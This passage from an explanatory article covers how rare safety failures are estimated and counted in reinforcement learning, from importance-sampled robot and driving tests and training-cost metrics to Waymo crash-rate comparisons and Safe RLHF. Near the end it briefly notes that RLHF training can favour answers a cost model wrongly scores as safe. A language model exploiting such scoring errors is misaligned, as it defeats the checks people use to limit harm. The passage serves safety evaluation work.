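The first two rows give medians over five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor saves far less in estimation because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate.

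The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, it takes about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a team that tested the humanoid for as long as it had trained could still see none. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results gave no way to choose among those 36. Using the predictor to choose instead gave a version that was more than three times as reliable.

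This assumes that the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low risk, and the estimate will probably be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This takes at most twice as many trials as random testing alone.

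### Adversarial traffic

For a car in traffic, the danger depends on what other drivers do throughout the episode as well as on the starting conditions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built simulated traffic that mostly behaves like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that a nearby car does something dangerous, such as cutting in. All other moments keep their natural probabilities and contribute a factor of 1 to the weight, which helps keep the weight from growing too large.

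The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data, which eliminated 99.3% of the steps in one experiment.

In the basic test, a simulated car drives 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6 million ordinary tests and once in 300 tests with adversarial traffic. Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, which takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million ordinary tests. With adversarial traffic, they needed an average of 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. To check for bias, they also ran 234 million ordinary tests, and the weighted crash rates from the adversarial tests matched the ordinary rates within the precision of the test.

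They then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million ordinary tests on each. That is about 100,000 times fewer, but nobody could drive 20 million ordinary tests on a track to check the result.

In one variant of the method, the network collected its training data using the same policy that it was learning. Its traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A tester who judged the traffic by how many crashes it caused would have been misled.

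*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the same principle to a driving test where one nearby vehicle becomes more aggressive while the rest drive naturally.

### A robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) recently applied this approach to robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They trained a network to score the risk of each situation, then used the scores to choose where to train and where to test. Their simulated four-legged robot, trained by reinforcement learning, crossed ground with bumps and hollows. The original policy failed an estimated 3.58 times per 10,000 runs, and the improved one 1.47 times. Each estimate comes from about 120,000 weighted runs. The original policy failed at least 681 times in its weighted runs, whereas the same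 number of ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures.

They also ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, with 95% intervals of 6.2% to 16.7% and 1.3% to 6.6%. The weights were very uneven. The *effective sample size*, (ΣW)² / ΣW², a common measure of this, was only 12.44 for the 50 trials. Even so, the intervals are narrower than 50 ordinary trials would give, because the failures mostly had low weights. But a single high-weight failure in a supposedly safe scene could have raised an estimate a lot.

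A more serious concern is that the same risk scores were used to help choose the training scenes, to decide during operation when a specialist policy should take over, and to select the test scenes. If the scores miss some kind of failure, the robot will get little training on it, the specialist may not take over, and the test will rarely include it. He and colleagues give every candidate situation some chance of selection, which keeps the estimate correct on average. They acknowledge that their intervals for the real robot leave out uncertainty in the risk model.

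### Finding a failure without knowing its rate

Many methods only search for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulations, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations. A search method that used reinforcement learning to choose the errors caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 simulations. Another, which repeatedly retrained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused nine collisions in 300.

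Only the random simulations put an upper limit on the truck's failure rate. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 0.15% per cut-in, assuming that real position errors follow the simulated distribution. Warner and colleagues didn't measure that distribution but chose it as an upper bound on the errors an acceptable sensor would produce. The 94.6% and 3% figures don't estimate the failure rate, because both methods deliberately chose harmful errors and the researchers didn't weight the results to correct for this.

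The number of failures a search finds is also a poor measure of how well it worked. The first method's collisions tended to follow a single pattern, while the second method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. Nine different collisions may be more useful than 284 similar ones to an engineer looking for faults to fix.

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) instead scores a search by coverage, the share of crash scenarios it finds in a set of tests based on real crashes. Its method found 96.83% of them. This is useful for checking known dangers. But predefined scenarios do not reflect how common each situation is in natural driving, so they cannot give a reliable crash rate (*TeraSim*, 2025).

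### When 100 episodes are not 100 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 100 clean episodes in ten warehouse layouts, ten in each, and the robot always behaves the same way in a given layout. The 100 episodes then count as only ten independent trials, so the upper limit on the share of layouts with violations is 26% instead of 3%.

Partial correlation has a milder effect. If N results have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. He and colleagues derive this formula for training data, but it also applies to test episodes. With 100 episodes and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as high, so the test is about as informative as nine independent episodes.

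Testing one trained policy also reveals little about the next policy the same algorithm would produce. Random testing of the five driving agents from Uesato and colleagues took between 200 and 2,700 episodes on average to find a failure, so the highest failure rate was about 13 times the lowest. Each training run counts as one trial when the claim is about the algorithm. If five out of five runs produce acceptable policies, up to 45% of future runs could still produce unacceptable ones.

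Choosing the policy with the best test record also biases the estimate of its violation rate. If a team trains 50 policies that are all exactly as good as A and tests each for 100 episodes, about 18 will have no violations. If the team chooses one of these, the rule of three would put its violation rate below 3%. That happens to be true here, but the clean record is no evidence that the chosen policy is better than the others. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes avoids this bias.

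### Policies that change after testing

Test results apply only to the tested policy. If an engineer retrains a robot to remove a failure, the new policy may have failures that the old one lacked. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long period without failure.

Software engineers have tried to avoid starting again after each fix by extrapolating from how reliability improved after earlier ones. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 as the number of failures found rose from 40 to 130, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The common faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program that had to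 meet an aircraft-level reliability requirement. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

Extrapolation seems even riskier for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fix. It is safer to use earlier results as a guide to where the new policy might fail, as Uesato and colleagues do, and to estimate its failure rate from new episodes.

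### Causes that the simulator lacks

No amount of testing in a simulator can reveal a failure whose cause is not in the simulator. Feng and colleagues describe driving conditions in six layers, including road layout, moving objects, weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, but their experiments mainly cover road layout and moving objects. Warner and colleagues vary only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so their simulations would not reveal failures caused by a truck not noticing a vehicle at all.

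Suppose a simulator doesn't include spills, but one real warehouse episode in 10,000 has a spill, and the robot always enters a walkway when there is one. The robot's real violation probability is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if importance sampling correctly estimates its probability in simulation as 1 in 10 million. To show that failures from all such missing causes are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 real episodes without a violation.

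## Should violations during training count?

Testing only the finished policy leaves out violations that occurred during training. Whether those should count depends mainly on where the training takes place.

A collision in a simulator hurts nobody, so only the finished policy matters for safety. Researchers who count violations in simulated training are usually using the simulator as a stand-in for training in the real world. A physical robot can do real damage while it learns, and its owner has to weigh that damage against what the finished policy will do later. A live service that keeps learning from its users never has a finished policy, so all of its violations happen during training.

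For a robot that trains first and then works for n episodes,

total violations = violations in training + n × violations per episode afterwards.

Suppose method X commits 1,000 violations in training and then 0.02 per episode, while method Y commits 100 in training and then 0.1 per episode. X has the lower total only after 11,250 episodes. One robot running ten episodes a day would take about three years to reach that point, but 100 copies would take about 11 days. Training violations therefore matter most for one-off machines and short deployments.

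In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, because very complex systems and interactions between humans and AI would be hard to simulate. Better simulators have since weakened that argument for robots. Tomilin and colleagues describe platforms that train policies at large scale in simulation and, in some cases, transfer them to physical machines.

### The training cost rate

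Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return and cost, along with the training cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. They want any measure of safety during training to cover everything the agent did in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. They call their choice "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It counts all costs, not only those above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. It is also easy to compare with a budget, since multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode.

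Comparing the cost rates of runs with very different lengths can mislead, because a longer run spreads a bad start over more steps. Suppose a robot commits 20,000 violations in its first million steps and one per 1,000 steps after that. Its training cost rate is 0.02 after 1 million steps and 0.0029 after 10 million, although the total has risen to 29,000 violations. If the violations are real, the total is the better measure of harm. The two measures always rank runs of equal length in the same order.

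Ray and colleagues also admit that the rate can be the same whether the cost is steady or swings widely, though they consider wide swings clearly worse.

### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Consider three training runs, each with 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25 per episode.

| | Steady run | Alternating run | Run with a bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 25 | 0 and 50 in turn | 250 in the first 100 episodes, then 0 |
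| Total cost | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Training cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Signed excess: sum of (cost − 25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided excess: sum of max(0, cost − 25) | 0 | 12,500 | 22,500 |
| Episodes over budget | 0% | 50% | 10% |

The signed excess is zero for all three runs because each episode below the budget offsets an episode above it. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the alternating run had kept to its budget, although it exceeded the budget in half of its episodes. The training cost rate has no negative terms to cancel, but comparing it with the budget has the same problem, because the average training episode was within budget in all three runs.

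The one-sided excess separates the three runs, but it ignores every violation within the budget. If each violation is a separate injury, all three runs did the same harm, and the total is the right measure. The one-sided excess is better when harm begins above some level. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of power grids, where violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. Giving a patient an unusually cautious dose later does not undo the harm from a dangerous one.

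### Guarantees that forbid cancellation

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*. Reward regret is how much less reward the agent collected during training than the best policy within the budget would have. Violation regret is the total excess over the budget. *Weak* regret uses signed differences, so good and bad episodes can cancel. *Strong* regret adds up only the shortfalls in reward or the excesses in cost.

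The difference matters for Lagrangian methods because they oscillate. In each cycle, the warehouse agent uses policy C, which is 0.8 over budget, for one round and policy B, which is 0.1 under budget, for eight. The weak regret for violations changes by 0.8 − 8 × 0.1 = 0 per cycle, while the strong regret grows by 0.8.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the known guarantees for standard Lagrangian methods covered only weak regret. They attribute this to the oscillation itself, not to a weakness in the proofs. Their own algorithm adds a bonus for randomness, which discourages abrupt changes of policy, and changes the price update to

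new λ = max(0, (1 − ητ) × λ + η × (estimated cost − d)),

with an upper limit on λ. The factor (1 − ητ), where τ (tau) is a small positive number, pulls the price towards zero at every update and damps its swings.

They prove that strong regret after K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The average excess per episode must therefore shrink towards zero, which never happens in the warehouse cycle. But the bound on this average shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

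The researchers tested the new algorithm on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard method oscillated and kept breaking its constraint indefinitely. Changing its learning rate changed the speed of the oscillations but not their size. The new method settled down, although the standard method looked better when measured by weak regret. The researchers tried six configurations of each algorithm and published the best one for each. They chose the settings by experiment because those in the proof would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

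Later algorithms have much better guarantees. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gives an algorithm whose strong regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which is the best possible order, so halving the bound on the average takes only four times as many episodes. FlexDOME, by Zuo and colleagues, keeps the total one-sided excess nearly constant, however long training lasts. It trains against a tighter budget than the real one, with a margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. Its guarantee on reward is weaker, since halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes.

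FlexDOME also guarantees that the latest policy approaches the best policy that stays within the budget. Several algorithms with square-root bounds guarantee this only for an average of all the policies from training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the latest policy matters more, because people deploy a single policy, not a mixture.

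Even strong regret lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones under the same policy, because it uses each policy's expected cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half has an expected cost of 25, so it adds nothing to the strong regret when the budget is 25.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) counts violations at every training step. Each state s has a danger level c(s) between 0 and 1, and the total violation is the sum of max(0, c(s) − threshold) over all training steps, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one, even in the same episode. The algorithm treats states as safe until it has evidence that they are unsafe. It then works backwards from the unsafe states to find those where every action might lead to danger, and avoids them where it can.

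With S states and T training steps, the total violation eventually grows no faster than √(ST), and Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed margin, as when the cost is always 0 or 1, the total stays below a limit that hardly depends on T. That limit can still be huge, because one of its terms is S² × (number of actions) × (steps per episode)², which is 20 million for a problem with 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode.

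None of these algorithms avoids violations completely. Müller and colleagues explain that, without extra information, an agent must try an action at least once to know that it is unsafe. Requiring zero violations during training therefore means requiring prior knowledge, such as a list of actions known to be safe.

### Similar final policies, different training

The CRAX benchmark shows how much final scores can leave out. Tomilin and colleagues measured *cumulative violation*, the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget over all of training, divided by the budget. Episodes below the budget count as zero, so a value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the budget. They also measured each method's learning speed by the area under its reward curve. They compared four constrained algorithms on the easiest level of all eight tasks, with ten seeds.

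P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. But it had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the budget, except one in which Point drives in circles. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID all exceeded the budget during training on that task but ended within it. FOCOPS never exceeded it but barely learned the task.

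PPO-PID, which damps the oscillation of the Lagrange multiplier, violated less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the budget. This is a good reason to prefer it for training on a physical robot, even though the final policies were similar.

Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation from evaluation episodes, not from everything the agent did while training. The measure could therefore undercount violations if the agent acts more randomly when it explores.

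A case study in OmniSafe's documentation reaches the opposite conclusion about P3O, so it remains unclear whether P3O is safe during training. On four tasks with five seeds, P3O's costs fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's and exceeded the limit less often. The difference may be due to shorter training (10 million steps, compared with 500 million in CRAX) or to the tasks and settings. The case study also removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is a poor choice for studying extreme violations because it can delete the most extreme ones.

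### Frequency of violations and recovery time

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and use three measures:

- **Violation frequency:** the share of epochs whose average cost is over budget.
- **Time to safety:** the number of epochs from the start of a breach until the average cost is back within budget.
- **Reward preservation:** the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

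CSPO adds a correction to a Lagrangian method whenever cost is over budget. The correction is smaller where a slight change in the policy would change the cost sharply, so that the agent does not overshoot.

On a task in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian finished with nearly equal costs (24.5 and 24.3) and returns within about 3% of each other. Their violation counts were also almost equal, at 123 and 122. But CSPO took an average of 5.2 epochs to recover from a breach, compared with 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian.

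The published counts seem to be epochs over budget, because if they were separate breaches, the total time over budget would often be longer than training itself. On that reading, CSPO had roughly 24 short breaches and PPO-Lagrangian about nine long ones, with the same total time over budget. CSPO's faster recovery would be valuable for a motor that overheats during a long breach, but would make little difference if each unsafe step did the same harm.

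Recovery time can also be shorter for an agent that breaks its budget more often. On the humanoid task, CSPO recovered in 4.9 epochs and CUP, an older method, in 6.3, but CSPO had 101 violations and CUP had 36. Reward preservation was close to 1 for both, so CUP seems to have the safer training record on that task, though its final return may still be worse.

The most serious limitation is that violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training. This is 3 million of the 10 million steps, and it includes the period when the agent has learned least about what is dangerous. An agent could exceed its budget in every one of those epochs and still have a violation frequency of zero. The exclusion is reasonable for studying whether a method's behavior stabilizes.

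Early violations can make up most of the total. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, studied a simpler problem in which an agent picks one ready-made controller at the start of each episode. In one simulation, a drone with six controllers had to limit how far it rose above its target height. Two earlier methods, whose penalty depends on the accumulated excess over the limit, with amounts under the limit counted as negative, took about 10,000 episodes to settle. More than half of their total violation occurred during those episodes.

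The method from Pandit and colleagues recalculates the penalty from scratch each time, so past safety does not reduce the penalty for later violations. If the estimated cost is within budget, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, it is just large enough to bring the estimate back to the budget. The method settled within 1,000 episodes on the drone task, and its one-sided excess was six to nine times lower than that of the earlier methods across two tasks.

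The other task was choosing a building's thermostat schedule, with one episode per day. With looser budgets than in the main experiment, the new method took about 600 to 1,500 episodes to settle. In a real building, that would mean between 20 months and four years of excess discomfort. A method that learns quickly by simulator standards can still be too slow to train where people will use it.

### Violations outside the training run

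A low count during training can also mean that the violations happened somewhere else, as with the staged violations in Recovery RL's training data.

Whether violations in recorded data belong in the total depends on why they happened. Training on existing accident reports causes no new harm, but violations that people stage to teach the agent count toward the method's total. The comparison between methods also depends on how many agents use the data. Suppose one method needs 500 staged violations and then causes 20 per robot, while another needs no recorded data but causes 300 per robot. For one robot, the first method causes 520 violations and the second 300. For ten robots, the totals are 700 and 3,000. It therefore makes sense to report the violations in the data separately, along with the number of agents that have used the data.

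Pretraining raises the same issue. Tomilin and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO on the hardest level of a task for half of the steps, then used the result as the starting point for a constrained algorithm, which trained for the other half. This improved results on a task where a two-legged robot steps around hazards, but on the robot-arm task, every constrained algorithm except FOCOPS ended over budget. Counting violations only from the start of constrained training would omit the half in which nothing discouraged them. That omission is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot the whole run should count.

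Tuning can add even more violations. A team might train a physical robot with six different settings and publish only the best run, which had 50 violations. If the other five runs caused 200 each, the real total is 1,050. Methods that need less tuning have an advantage that final scores don't show. Belouadah and colleagues chose one strength for CSPO's correction in navigation tasks and another in running tasks. They also tested a version that adjusts the strength automatically, which controlled cost about as well but didn't consistently earn more reward. On real hardware, the automatic version might still be the better choice if it saved several training runs.

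When a person or backup controller prevents a violation, the harm never happens, so adding it to the total would make a well-supervised robot look as dangerous as an unsupervised one. But leaving prevented violations out entirely hides how much the robot depends on its supervisor. Suppose a robot tries to enter a walkway 1,000 times and a guard stops it 990 times. The warehouse has had 10 violations, but another warehouse using the robot without a guard could expect about 1,000. The figure of 10 measures the robot and guard together, so it applies only if the guard stays. Anyone who plans to remove the guard also needs the number of interventions, and preferably a test of the policy on its own, like the one Wang, Yuan and Ren ran with TU-Recovery's recovery policy switched off.

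Violations can also occur while a backup controller is being developed, before training starts. Pandit and colleagues need to know how far below the budget some safe controller can stay, because that margin determines the largest penalty their method may use. Someone must first build that controller and measure its margin. If engineers did this on the real machine, any violations in those tests belong in the project's total, even though the learning algorithm did not cause them.

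## Do these measures hold up outside simulated control tasks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators, where a tester can see every state and record every violation. Self-driving cars and language models are harder to assess because they interact with the public and reinforcement learning is only one part of a larger system.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities but does its reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that receives rewards and penalties in a simulator, and a second model, the Critic, that evaluates its driving. Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other cars wouldn't react to the simulated car (Waymo, 2026). On real roads, a separate layer of software checks the trajectories the driving model proposes, and remote staff can advise the car in unusual situations.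 Waymo's crash rate therefore measures the policy and its safeguards together, as with the warehouse robot and its guard.

### Crashes per mile and miles per crash

Crashes per million miles is a violation rate that measures exposure by distance. Its inverse, miles per crash, is reward per violation with distance as the reward. Distance works better in this ratio than most rewards because it has a natural zero and is never negative.

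By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Humans, crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) | Waymo, miles per crash | Humans, miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) | 1.5 million | 270,000 |
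| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) | 3.4 million | 620,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) | 90 million | 4.7 million |

The published reductions imply 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes, respectively. The intervals above are Poisson intervals for those counts and treat the human rate as exact. With only three serious crashes, the true figure could be from about 31 million to 440 million miles per crash, but even the low end is far better than the human figure. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to show a significant difference, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculated test lengths.

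Waymo prefers crashes per mile to miles per crash, and illustrates why with an example from a checklist of research practices. One system drives 1 million miles per crash where the human figure is 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where the human figure is 250,000. Both beat the human figure by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50% fewer.

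Miles driven are also an imperfect measure of useful work. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. If the same were true of all Waymo's miles, only about 750,000 of the 1.5 million miles per injury crash would be with a passenger. Total miles are still the right denominator for measuring the danger to other people on the road, since an empty car can also hit a pedestrian.

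### How reporting rules change the result

The most detailed independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. US rules at the time required Waymo to report even trivial contact, while the data on human drivers included only crashes recorded by the police. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting "maybe" as yes.

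Their published counts show how much depends on this judgement. The human rate was 4.06 crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The 95% interval for the main result is a reduction of 60% to 75%. It accounts for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for disagreement about which crashes to count, and that disagreement matters more here.

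Counting only crashes with injuries reduces underreporting, but people don't report all of those either. Waymo raises its injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues made no such adjustment and still found that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo, with an interval from 68% to 89%. Part of that reduction comes from empty cars, since about half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.

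Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

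The rates being compared must also use the same unit. A crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company's own record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the national crash rate of 1.9 would make the company look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

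Most other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports, but can't show how often crashes happen. A crash type can make up a larger share of a company's crashes even if it happens less often per mile. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, although the interval just includes no difference. The share was higher because the gap between Waymo and human drivers was even larger for other crashes, but it could be mistaken for a sign that Waymo's cars brake unpredictably.

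### Roads, cities and software releases

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rates it compares them with are 1.95 and 6.71. Its reduction relative to human drivers is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. Moving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would increase Waymo's overall reduction even if no car drove any better.

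The choice of human crash rate matters even within one city. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used a human injury-crash rate of 1.27, less than a fifth of the 6.71 Waymo used. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the dense areas where its cars do most of their driving, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, since driving downtown is riskier for anyone. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

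*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human crash rates that differ even more: one per 800,000 km in the US as a whole and one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Location explains only part of the difference, because the national figure counts only police-reported crashes, while the San Francisco figure seems to include minor crashes.

The latest peer-reviewed results compare Waymo's crash rates with human rates by type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. Estimates for rarer types of crash are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval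 from 0.38 to 3.69.

All of these comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". Three cars had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. A crash rate would therefore leave out these incidents, while a count of entries into prohibited states would include all of them. The ban doesn't contradict the crash record, which covers surface streets.

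Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who warns that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from old miles may not describe the current car. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are right. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have about 13 in its first 10 million miles instead of the expected 7, but Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. A regulator watching only that rate would probably miss the change.

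### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure

A *disengagement* happens when a safety driver takes control from the automated system because of a technical failure or other concern. California has required companies to report disengagements during testing since 2014, and people have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, covers more than 9 million test miles and says disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

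The main problem is that a disengagement records a human decision, not a harm. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they take over 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems imminent, and they take over five times. The first company has 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second has 20,000, even though the second company's test is more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier roads. The reports leave out cars operating under deployment permits, which are the ones that carry the public.

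California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the state dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. They must also report immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

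The proposed definition of hard braking was a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A computer can count such events without human judgement. But the count includes braking hard to avoid a child, which is good driving, and leaves out cars that should have braked and didn't. The measure is therefore most useful alongside crash data.

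### Training language models with a separate cost

For a language model, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is the policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to score responses by predicting which ones people prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, a useless answer and a dangerous one can receive the same score.

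In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and label each response safe or unsafe. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness data and a *cost model* on the harm data. The cost model gives harmful responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. They then used a Lagrangian method to maximise average reward while holding average cost below a limit.

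After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, the small open model it was trained from. But this comparison doesn't show how much the constraint limited helpfulness, which would require comparing the final model with one trained the same way without the constraint.

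Negative costs again let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) penalises only the positive part of the cost for each prompt, so an especially harmless answer to one user can't make up for a harmful answer to another.

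*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses sampling error. Its method trains a model against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, then tests the finished model and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. This reduces the risk of accepting an unsafe model because of a lucky test sample, but it doesn't correct errors in how the cost model scores harm. Training can make these errors more common, because it favours responses that earn a high reward and that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

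### What counts as one violation, and out of how many?

Harmful answers are harder to count than entries into a prohibited area of a warehouse, because there is often no clear line between a harmful answer and a harmless one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses three stand-ins for whether responses give useful instructions for making dangerous substances: the probability of one specific harmful text, the probability of a key word within that text, and the share of sampled responses that contain the key word. The first takes little computation but misses every other wording. The third is closer to what matters, but it needs many samples and would also count a refusal that mentioned the word.

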